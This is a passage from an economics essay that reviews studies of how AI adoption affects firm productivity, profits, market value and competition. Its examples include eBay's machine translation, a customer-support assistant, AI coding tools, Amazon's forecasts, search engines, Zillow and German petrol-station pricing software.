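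The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A separate analysis of changes within about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017 also linked AI to lower productivity. The analysis rests on the assumption that almost none of the firms used AI in 2012, which is plausible given how few did in 2017.

Productivity fell most at older plants. Many gave up management routines that had worked well, such as tracking performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. This accounts for about half of their loss in productivity. Young firms, which had fewer established routines to disrupt, coped better, especially those that aimed to grow by entering new markets.

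The comparison itself may explain some of the apparent loss. Most of the plants belonged to firms with several plants, and McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI became 40% more productive when other plants in the same firm used it. That figure is implausibly large, but even a small effect would make AI users look worse, because the comparison group would include plants that benefited from AI.

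Firms that already used AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Among younger plants, each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% employment growth, while overall manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. These results cover only firms that survived, so they probably overstate how well early adopters did.

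How long the fall in productivity lasted is unknown, because the data do not show the year each plant started using AI and they end in 2022. Growth had picked up for the early adopters by 2021, but that does not show they had fully recovered. Even if the 2% were an annual figure, a plant that had lost 44% of its productivity would need almost 30 years to recover it. Either the typical fall was much smaller than 44%, or most of the plants that suffered it had not recovered.

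### Why productivity results differ

The two American studies measured different uses of AI in different kinds of firms. Babina and colleagues counted people with the skills to build AI, mostly at large companies. The factory index counted any use, including AI that came with purchased software, at plants averaging 170 employees. A company with its own AI team may be better able to adapt a system to its work, which would explain why the listed companies grew without a visible fall in productivity.

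Few surveys record whether a firm built its AI or bought it. According to Castellacci, one that does is a French survey that Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli used in a 2026 study. He cites their work for the conclusion that AI's effects on productivity are positive on average but still limited. Estimates vary widely, and he thinks one reason is that studies average over very different uses. For example, a firm with an excellent forecasting system and an unused chatbot is counted as a single AI user.

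The productivity gain from AI also seems to depend on a firm's technical field. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022. It used patents to measure each field's "readiness", meaning how far the field had already combined its own technology with AI. A company's AI capabilities raised its productivity more in fields with higher readiness. In drug discovery, for example, early AI projects struggled because biological data were scattered or inaccessible, while later projects could use large databases and better computational chemistry methods.

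Zeng and colleagues found that the effect came from progress in the field as a whole, much of it academic, and not from companies moving into more promising fields. This finding helps explain when AI creates value, but such progress gives no company an obvious lead over its direct competitors, because they work in the same field and can use the same advances.

### Profit margins

The S&P 500 study covers 510 companies from 2016 to 2025, so it includes the first years of generative AI. Overall, it found no significant link between AI use and revenue per employee. But outside the technology sector, companies that were exploring AI or had built it into a few products or processes had about 4% less revenue per employee than when they reported no use. The difference remains when they are compared with companies in the same sector and year.

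Profit margins followed more of a J-shaped pattern. Outside the technology sector, margins were 2.7 percentage points lower at companies that used AI in a few products or processes, and 12.6 points higher at companies that had integrated it deeply. When companies are compared with others in the same sector and year, the lower margin among light adopters is no longer statistically significant, while deep adopters' margins are 15 points higher.

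There are two reasons to doubt a gain that large. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the top level. The scoring method could also produce such a gain by itself. To score 5, a company's report had to present AI as central to its financial performance, and a more profitable company has more reason to write that.

The curve also follows how deeply a company has adopted the technology, not how long ago it started, so it does not show that a company with a disappointing pilot will earn more if it persists. Companies that expected large gains may have adopted more deeply than others. The researchers say their results are correlations and do not show causation.

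### Market value

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it can rise before a benefit appears in the accounts. In the study by Babina and colleagues, market value grew only slightly faster than sales. Investors seem to have valued these companies more highly mainly because the companies had grown.

The S&P 500 study used Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Technology companies had a q about 13% to 15% higher when they reported any AI use than when they reported none. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared companies in the same sector and year. Investors had raised the value of the whole technology sector during the AI boom, and companies that used AI more than their peers gained little on top of that increase.

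Outside technology, deep adopters at first appeared to have a 23% lower q. Much of the gap came from two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, whose share prices had fallen because of weak demand and slower customer growth. The result is weak evidence about AI because it depends so heavily on those two companies.

Investors can also be wrong. The study cites the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose more than 600% after it announced that it would become "NewBird AI". A rise in market value after a company adopts AI is evidence of what investors believe, but it takes years of profit figures to tell whether they were right.

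### Whether adopters pulled ahead of their rivals

Growth relative to competitors is closer to a test of advantage than productivity is. Babina and colleagues found that companies that invested more in AI staff outgrew others in the same broad sector, and their lead lasted at least five years. Taking customers from direct competitors cannot explain all of this growth, because industries that invested more in AI staff also grew faster as a whole, with total sales about 17% higher for each standard deviation of investment. Some of the growth may still have come at the expense of other industries.

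The same industries became more concentrated. The largest company's share of sales rose by an extra 1.4 percentage points, although this result is only weakly significant with the full controls. A broader measure that included unlisted firms showed a larger increase. This fits the theory that AI favours companies with a lot of data through a data feedback loop. But concentration could also rise if large companies were growing faster for other reasons, and Babina and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase.

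By contrast, McElheran and colleagues argue from the factory results that AI may eventually make industries less concentrated if established firms lose more than young ones when they adopt it. Both views could be right, since large companies are not always old. Among the listed companies, younger ones invested somewhat more in AI once the researchers allowed for size and other characteristics.

This growth, like the Italian adopters' gains, is weak evidence of a lasting advantage, because most competitors had not yet hired AI staff in response. The adopters were in much the same position as firm A in the two-firm example before firm B buys the tool.

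The technology sector in the S&P 500 study comes closer to a market in which rivals have responded. By 2025, 62% of its companies used AI in production or had integrated it deeply, and only 5% did not mention using it. The deepest adopters in the sector had profit margins 2.6 percentage points higher than similar companies in the same year, compared with 15 points outside technology. Competition may have removed much of the gain, as the two-firm model predicts. But there were so few deep adopters outside technology that the difference between the sectors could also reflect which companies happened to be among them.

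## Experiments and staged rollouts

An experiment can remove the selection bias that affects studies of company accounts. If researchers randomly choose which workers or firms get a tool, those with and without it will be alike on average in ability, ambition and everything else. With enough participants, researchers can attribute a clear difference in later results to the tool.

Few companies assign software to staff at random, but many introduce it in stages because they cannot train everyone at once. The results of people still waiting for the tool can then be used to estimate what would have happened without it. This works almost as well as random assignment if the order of the rollout is unrelated to how people's results would have changed anyway. The comparison is misleading if managers start with staff who were already improving.

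Most of these studies take place inside one company, so they can show that a tool creates value but reveal little about whether the company gained on its rivals.

### Machine translation on eBay

One of the clearest results from the machine learning of the 2010s comes from eBay, which in 2014 replaced Bing Translator with its own ML system for translating buyers' searches and the titles of items for sale. When a buyer in Latin America searched American listings for "celulares", the new system translated the word as "cell phones", whereas Bing had translated it as "cellular". Three language experts judged translations of the 500 most common searches. A majority of them accepted 91.4% of the new system's translations, a moderate improvement over 84.4% for Bing's.

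In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) compared American exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America with exports to countries where eBay's translation had not changed. The two had moved in parallel in the year before the switch. In the six months after it, the quantity sold to Latin America rose by 17.5% relative to the other countries. Dizikes, in *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, reports that the increase in trade was 10.9% in the published version.

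eBay chose where to introduce the system, so this was not a true lottery, but the details point to translation as the cause. Sales grew more for items with long titles, and more for antiques and clothing than for standard products such as phones, which need less description. The number of new buyers registering in Latin America did not rise unusually, which makes an advertising campaign an unlikely explanation.

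The benefit came quickly because buyers and sellers could carry on as before. Brynjolfsson told Dizikes that most uses of machine learning require more complicated changes and take longer to produce benefits, which is the reasoning behind the J-curve.

Every American seller got the new translations at the same time, so the system gave none of them an obvious lead over the others. The value of exports rose by 13.1%, less than the quantity, so the average price fell by about 4%. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu suggest that sellers were competing harder, and conclude that buyers gained more than sellers.

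That conclusion is plausible, but the price evidence for it is weak. Exports rose by about 19% for products worth less than $10 and by about 14% for those worth $50 or more. This shift towards cheap goods would have lowered the average price even if no seller had cut prices. The study also has no figures for sellers' profits, and it does not show whether eBay took business from other marketplaces.

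### An assistant for customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large software company. From 2020 the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which suggested replies during chats. The assistant's vendor had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. Udacity did something similar with its sales team, but here a staggered rollout provided a comparison group.

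Only two trainers taught people to use the assistant, in small three-hour sessions. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so the service could keep running. As a result, people doing the same job in the same office got the assistant at different times.

Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by workers who never got it. But the workers who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour before then. When Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared each worker with their own earlier results and adjusted for growing experience, the gain was 15%. Well over half of the gap was therefore not due to the assistant. Results were similar in a pilot where the company chose about 25 workers at random to get the assistant. But the control group's records were missing, so the researchers compared those workers with everyone else who lacked the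 assistant.

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly, perhaps because following a suggestion was easier than thinking of a better reply. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. Some of this was probably learning, since people who had used the assistant for several months also handled chats faster when it broke down. That estimate is rough because breakdowns were rare.

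A 15% rise in issues resolved per hour cuts the labour needed for each issue by about 13%. The company may also have saved on recruitment, because newer workers became less likely to leave. It may have paid some of the gain to staff, since bonuses for meeting targets made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. The study has no data on wages or profits, so it cannot show how the company and its workers divided the gain.

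### Gaps between workers and gaps between firms

A tool that helps weak workers most might also help weak firms catch up. Suppose experienced support workers resolve 2.5 issues an hour and novices resolve 1.8, and an assistant raises the novices' rate to 2.4 without changing the experienced workers' rate. Company A's staff are 80% experienced, while company B's are 80% novices.

| | Company A | Company B | A's lead |
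|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the assistant | 2.36 an hour | 1.94 an hour | 22% |
| Both have it | 2.48 | 2.42 | 2% |
| Only A has it | 2.48 | 1.94 | 28% |

If both companies adopt the assistant, A loses almost all the advantage it had from its experienced staff. If only A adopts it, the gap between the companies grows even though the gap between A's own workers shrinks. Large and well-managed firms have tended to adopt AI first, so the second outcome is more likely, at least for a while.

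The source of the training data also matters. A vendor that trains one assistant on all its customers' chats would spread the methods of firm A's best workers to firm B. If it trains a separate assistant for each customer, B's novices can learn only from B's best workers, and A keeps any lead its best workers have over B's.

AI does not always help the weakest workers most, either. In programming, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found in *Who is using AI to code?* that the benefits seemed to go to experienced developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that less active programmers had larger percentage gains, but from a very low starting point. With coding agents that work alongside the programmer, the least active quarter increased their output by 217%, from about 0.4 saved code changes a week to 1.3. The most active quarter increased theirs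 by 62%, from about 21 a week to 34, so the absolute gap between the two groups widened.

### From writing code to finished software

Software development leaves a record at every stage, so researchers can follow a gain from a single task to the market. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their monthly pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code.

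*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the study could compare each one's output before and after, relative to developers whose use had not changed. Its main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%.

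The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Two methods that compare new users only with people who had not yet started give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in codebases begun since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which could be due to chance. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a young company may gain more from AI coding tools than an established rival with a lot of old code.

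The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The company relied increasingly on automated review, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The data also don't show whether the company sold more software. Spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

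Demirer and colleagues followed the chain further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison group because many were probably using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete (which suggests code as the programmer types), agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

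| Stage | Output compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast, because the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, which cannot publish a release themselves. If those agents are also left out of the commit figure, commits rose by about 145%. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss.

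### Why the gain shrinks

Each stage needs the output of the previous stage and also human work, such as testing, reviewing and deciding what is ready to publish. If AI multiplies the code but people have no more time to deal with it, their time becomes the bottleneck. Economists call this the weak-link hypothesis. The estimates by Demirer and colleagues imply roughly this relationship at each stage:

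output = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25 × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here x is the amount arriving from the previous stage and h is the human work available, both as multiples of their level before AI. Autocomplete multiplied the number of lines changed by 3.28. With h still at 1, the formula predicts that the number of files changed will be multiplied by 1.54, and the measured figure was 1.51. Even unlimited code would multiply files changed by only 1.59. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives a rise of about 9% in releases, compared with a measured 10%.

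Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's values to match the autocomplete data, so the close fit does not independently confirm the formula. Coding agents raised output in the middle stages by much more than the formula predicts, probably because they also took over some of the human work there. The bottleneck can therefore move as the tools improve, and future gains may shrink less by the time software is released.

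Software also needs users after its release. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the apps released each month in 2025 received about as many ratings in total over their first three months as those released each month in 2024. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

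Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may go unnoticed because people have limited time and app stores can promote only so many. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. Their app-store data also leave out improvements to existing apps and software that companies write for their own use, which is where many ordinary businesses would expect to benefit. But for a company that sells new apps, the results suggest that faster coding alone brings few extra customers.

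### Practice or better models

Both studies found that the gains from coding tools grew over time, but they suggest different causes. At the company with the doubling target, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. That study could not separate the effect of practice from that of better AI models, because developers used the tools more heavily just as new models came out.

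Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The gain leveled off over several months, then rose sharply when a much better model arrived in late 2025. Autocomplete users, whose model stayed the same, showed no such growth. Gradual practice is unlikely to explain a sudden rise at that moment, so better models seem to be the more important cause, at least for this group.

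How long an early adopter can stay ahead depends on what causes the gain. If it comes from months of practice, rivals need months to match it, but if it comes mainly from better models, they can get most of it by subscribing to those models.

### Trials that randomise whole firms

A trial that randomly assigns whole firms can measure effects on customers and revenue as well as on the speed of particular tasks. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant that offered business advice. The assistant had no clear effect on average, but it helped owners whose businesses were already doing well and hurt those with weaker businesses.

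The gap between these firms therefore widened, whereas the gap between support workers narrowed. This may be because a support worker gets a suggested reply to a specific customer, while a business owner has to decide what to ask, judge whether the advice is sound and find the money to act on it.

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. The trial randomised information rather than access to AI. The treated start-ups learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, which prompted them to look for uses across more of their own business. They found 44% more uses than the control group and completed 12% more tasks. They were also 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

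This is some of the strongest evidence that knowing where to use AI matters as much as having it, as the theory of complementary assets implies. The revenue figure is less reliable than the others because start-ups' revenues vary so much that a few big successes in one group can change its average a lot.

Even a correctly measured gain over untreated firms may not last once every firm has the same tool or knowledge. Suppose a town has 100 cafés with 1,000 customers each, and a researcher gives ten of them, chosen at random, an AI marketing tool. Those ten gain 90 customers each, all from the other 90 cafés, which lose ten each. The researcher compares 1,090 customers with 990 and correctly finds that treated cafés have 10% more. If all 100 cafés then get the tool and it works equally well for each, they all go back to 1,000 customers.

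Randomisation does not prevent this error, because the treated cafés changed the results of the cafés used for comparison. A better design would give the tool to a tenth of the cafés in some towns and to most of them in others. If the tool only moves customers from one café to another, total sales will be about the same in both kinds of town, and cafés without it will do worse in the towns where most of their rivals have it.

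Firms can also lose the gain from a tool that creates real value, as in the two-firm example. The start-ups' knowledge looks fairly easy to copy, since they learned it from what other firms had done. Their gains are more likely to last if the customers they won early are reluctant to switch, or supply data that a later rival cannot get.

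## Case studies and market data: who keeps the gains

Large online companies have the most customers and the most data, so any lasting advantage from data should be easiest to see among them.

### Amazon's demand forecasts

Amazon forecasts each product's weekly sales to decide how much to order. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov, Hortaçsu and Suzuki, 2019) uses these forecasts to test whether more data makes predictions more accurate. It examines the effects of T, the number of weeks a product had been on sale, and N, the number of products in its category. Statistical theory suggests that one part of the forecast error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and another in proportion to 1/√N. If so, four times as much history halves the first part, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original amount.

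Amazon's forecasts were more accurate for products with longer histories, though each addition to the history helped less. Having more products in a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. Forecasts also improved over the years when history length and category size were the same, which suggests that Amazon's models and technology were getting better.

These results weaken the case for a data feedback loop, in which more users lead to a better product. A product's sales history grows by one week every week, however many customers Amazon has. A smaller retailer that has sold the same kettle for as long has an equally long history, and when a new kettle comes out, both retailers start with no sales history for it. The improvement from better models may still give Amazon an advantage, but it comes from skill and investment, not from the amount of data.

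The study has limits. Amazon's categories were already large, so the results show little about what a shop with 50 products would gain from having 500. Having more customers also makes weekly sales less erratic, which could help Amazon in a way that counting weeks and products would miss. Bajari was also Amazon's chief economist, at a time when regulators were starting to ask whether large companies' data kept competitors out.

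### Search engines

A search engine can learn from which results people click. This protects the market leader only if more data produces better results and better results attract more users.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested whether more user data improves search results at Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. They drew 5,000 queries at random, from very common to very rare. In April 2020 Cliqz answered each query with the same algorithm but different amounts of its click data, from all of it down to 0.1%. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

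For common queries, quality stopped improving once the algorithm had about 20% of the data, and Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still improving when the algorithm had all the data, and Google's results were much better. Cliqz's users typed each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74% of searches.

That percentage would be lower for a search engine with more users, because a query that is rare at Cliqz may be common at Google. This puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, but the experiment could not show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

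Sen (2024) describes a larger experiment at a search engine that used the market leader's data to suggest how users might complete their queries. For 108 days the company stopped using this data for a random selection of its 2.3 million users. Klein and colleagues report that clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6%. The data was clearly useful, but the suggestions kept most of their value without it.

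In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied both data and users' choices. They used search logs from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how results for a new query improve as more people search for it. The share of people who click on the top result rises by 6.1 percentage points between the first search and the 5,000th, or about half a point each time the number of searches doubles. With Google's data, the average share of people who click on Bing's top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

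The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If each doubling of data adds about the same amount, a company with a thousandth of the leader's data is ten doublings, or about five points, behind. Microsoft's Bing has roughly an eighth of Google's searches on American desktop computers, which puts it only three doublings behind. A shortage of data can therefore seriously handicap a start-up while making little difference to Microsoft.

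Better results also seem to attract few users. In an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and reversed the order of Bing's results for a random subset of them. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as nine points. Combining their estimates, they predict that giving Bing all of Google's data would leave Google's market share unchanged at 88.9%.

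Users' habits and their unfamiliarity with Bing seem to protect Google more than its data does. In an experiment, only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing when asked to pick a search engine. But of those who had accepted $10 to try Bing, 33% kept it after two weeks, often because it was better than they had expected. If everyone thought about which search engine to use, could switch without effort and knew how good both were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, because most people prefer it.

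Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data sharing speculative, partly because it relies only on new queries. Several of them have worked for Microsoft, and one has consulted for Google in litigation. Their result also concerns an established competitor, so data could still keep companies like Cliqz from becoming competitors at all.

A court case may provide a direct test of Allcott and colleagues' prediction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) requires Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. The court had found that Google's contracts to be the default search engine illegally kept rivals from collecting enough data to compete. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that preparations have been slow enough to worry the judge. Both sides have also appealed,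 and *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. If competitors get the data and still gain no users, the prediction will look much stronger.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, had estimated the value of about 100 million homes when it began buying houses in 2018. It made offers based partly on its software's estimates, repaired the houses it bought and tried to resell them within a few months. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. That November it said it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back.

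Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. A company that buys a house in June and sells it in November has to predict November prices. If it expects prices to rise by 5% and they stay flat, it loses the expected gain on every house it bought, even if it valued each one accurately in June.

A second problem, adverse selection, would arise even if the market behaved as expected. Suppose 100 houses look identical in Zillow's data, but 50 are worth $280,000 and 50 are worth $320,000, because of things like damp or noisy neighbours. The software values them all at $300,000, which is right on average. If Zillow offers that price, only the owners of the worse houses accept, and Zillow loses $20,000 on each purchase.

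More records of past sales don't solve the problem if only the owners know the missing facts. Inspections help, and so do owners of good houses who will accept a low price for a quick sale. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, found that companies of this kind concentrated on houses that software could value accurately, as a company would if it were worried about what sellers knew.

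Nobody outside Zillow can say how much of its losses came from adverse selection and how much from forecast errors. Separating the two would require the later sale prices of the houses whose owners refused Zillow's offers. If those houses sold for more, relative to Zillow's estimates, than the houses it bought, adverse selection contributed to the losses. If both groups fell short of the estimates by the same amount, forecast errors caused them.

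Management decisions probably mattered too. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that Zillow had raised its offers to catch up with Opendoor, its largest competitor. The market alone cannot explain Zillow's losses, because Opendoor made a gross profit in the same quarter that Zillow wrote down the value of its houses. But Opendoor lost more than $900 million in one quarter of 2022, after the housing market weakened. Better software or bolder managers than a rival's give a firm little protection from falling prices when both firms own thousands of houses.

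### Petrol stations with pricing software

When competing firms adopt the same cost-saving tool, their customers usually benefit from lower prices. Software that sets prices can have the opposite effect.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which could easily buy algorithmic pricing software from 2017. No list of adopters existed, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly. Most of the changes they found came at about the time the software spread. To account for differences between stations that adopted the software and those that didn't, they used adoption decisions by brands' headquarters as an instrument, since these are unlikely to depend on conditions at a single station.

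Margins rose at stations that had local competitors but not at stations that had none. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. In a 2020 draft, Assad and her co-authors reported an average rise of 9% for stations with competitors. In two-station markets, they found a rise of 28% where both stations had adopted and no change where only one had. The percentages differ between drafts, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

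If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, it should also have raised them at stations without competitors. A brand's headquarters might have made other changes when it bought the software, but most such changes would also have affected those stations.

Varian explains how two stations can keep prices high without any agreement. Software that quickly matches a rival's price cut removes most of the reward for making one. Suppose each station sells 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €500. One cuts its price by a cent, and its sales rise to a rate of 7,000 litres a day, which would earn it €630. If its rival takes a day to match the cut, the station gains €130. If the rival's software matches it within an hour, the station gains about €5, and then both earn €50 a day less for as long as the lower price lasts.

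The stations may also have had the same supplier. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a developer whose software was popular in Germany. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility that a shared supplier acts as a hub through which competing customers coordinate their prices. Higher margins alone cannot show whether this happened or whether each station's software reacted independently to the other's prices.

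In either case, the stations made more money without gaining an advantage over each other. Both margins rose and drivers paid more, whereas in the two-firm example a cost-saving tool raised one firm's margin at its rival's expense and buyers paid less. With the numbers above, a 28% rise in the stations' margins would cost drivers 2.8 cents a litre and bring each station another €140 a day.

Researchers who looked only at adopters' profits could easily mistake this for competitive advantage, because profits rose after adoption and stayed high after everyone had adopted. To tell the two apart, they need to know what happened to prices and to competitors' profits. The firms also captured value that the technology may never have created, since their gain came from drivers paying more.

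### How much innovators usually keep

Customers normally do much better than those drivers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth across most of the American economy, rather than adding up the results of individual inventions. His estimates imply that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain from an innovation, and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up. If a new process saves €100 a year, the innovator keeps €7 in the first year, €5.60 in the second and €4.48 in the third. After 15 years, it has kept about €34 of the €1,500 saved, or 2.3%.

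The 2.2% is an average, and some innovators do far better. It also includes only profit above an ordinary return on capital, so a firm can earn back what it spent on an innovation and still appear to have kept very little. Even so, the expectations reported in the 2017 survey look optimistic beside it. If machine learning resembles earlier innovations, most companies that use it well will pass on most of the gain.

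### What the suppliers earn

Firms that use AI also have to share the gain with the companies that sell it. Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for fast-growing companies it is higher than what they received over the past year.

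Customers would not pay this much unless they expected AI to be worth at least the price. But high revenue can go together with large losses, because both companies have to pay for computing power, staff and the training of new models. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion and spent $6.7 billion on research and development alone, according to the news site The Information. Revenue has grown enormously since then, and costs have presumably grown too, so these figures don't show whether either company makes a profit today.

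The suppliers pay some of their revenue to their own suppliers, especially cloud companies and chip makers. Bloomberg put large technology companies' spending on AI computing at $650 billion for 2026. Only part of that is a cost for OpenAI and Anthropic that year, since the equipment lasts for several years and much of it runs the technology companies' own products. DeLong argues in *Rashomon-AI* that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are investing so heavily to stop companies like OpenAI from coming between them and their users. If he is right, part of the spending is defensive, and it may benefit customers more than shareholders.

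Varian warned in 2018 that if machine learning services became standardised, suppliers could end up cutting prices until they barely covered their costs. He expected them to try to avoid this by competing on speed and accuracy, but was unsure how much customers would pay for further improvement. The $100 billion suggests that many will pay a great deal for better models, at least while the improvements are large.

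### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. This 750-fold drop was much faster than the average rate.

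If prices fall 13-fold a year, a capability that costs a firm €1.3 million today would cost a rival €100,000 next year and less than €8,000 the year after. The first firm would also benefit from lower prices, but it could no longer count on the expense to keep rivals out.

The two-firm example shows both effects. At a fee of €200,000 a year, only firm A bought the tool, because firm B's poor records made it worth less to B. If the fee falls 13-fold, to about €15,000, B buys it as well, because the tool would raise its profit by €92,000 before the fee. The table shows profits after the fee, in millions of euros a year.

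| | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| High fee, only A buys | 1.615 | 1.215 |
| Low fee, both buy, B's records are still poor | 1.691 | 1.291 |
| Low fee, both buy, the tool works equally well for both | 1.485 | 1.485 |

In the second row, A saves €185,000 on the fee and loses €108,000 because B is now a stronger competitor. A is better off overall. Buyers are also better off, because both firms charge less than before. A keeps an advantage only because its records are better.

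A does worse in the third row than in the first, although it pays far less for the tool. This could happen if newer AI can work with B's messy records, so that A's good ones no longer matter. Cheaper AI helps an adopter keep its advantage only if the AI does not also replace the asset behind that advantage.

AI is still a sizable expense for some firms despite falling prices, because they use more of it and move to better models. At the software company that set out to double its developers' output, spending on the main coding tool rose about twentyfold in nine months. A firm that always buys the newest model may stay ahead of rivals that wait for the price to fall, but it has no lead over rivals that buy the model just as early.

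## Arguments from business adoption to the arrival of general AI

Some people have used the evidence about firms to answer a different question: how far off general AI was. Their argument has four steps.

1. If general AI were near, its forerunners would already be very useful.
2. Very useful tools spread quickly and reward the firms that use them.
3. Around 2018, machine learning had done little of either.
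4. General AI was therefore probably far off.

Even if machine learning had disappointed most firms by 2018, it would not follow that general AI was far off. General AI might arrive without useful tools coming first, or useful tools might spread slowly.

### Who argued this way

At the end of 2016 the economist Robin Hanson, in *This AI boom will also bust*, compared machine learning to an improvement in pipes. Most of the value of pipes is in small ones, so an invention that works only on giant pipes saves much less money than one that makes every pipe cheaper, though it makes a better news story. Hanson thought the new machine learning methods were like the giant-pipe invention. They needed a lot of data and skilled staff, while most firms that asked for them needed to tidy their records and use linear regression, a much older and simpler statistical method.

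A well-known 2013 estimate put 47% of American jobs at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning were about to have an effect that large, "we should also see an awe-inspiring rate of success" among the firms trying it. But people in the business told him that most attempts produced less value than older methods would have. He concluded that the technology could not remake the world economy in two decades. This doesn't imply that general AI was far off, because general AI might come from a different kind of software.

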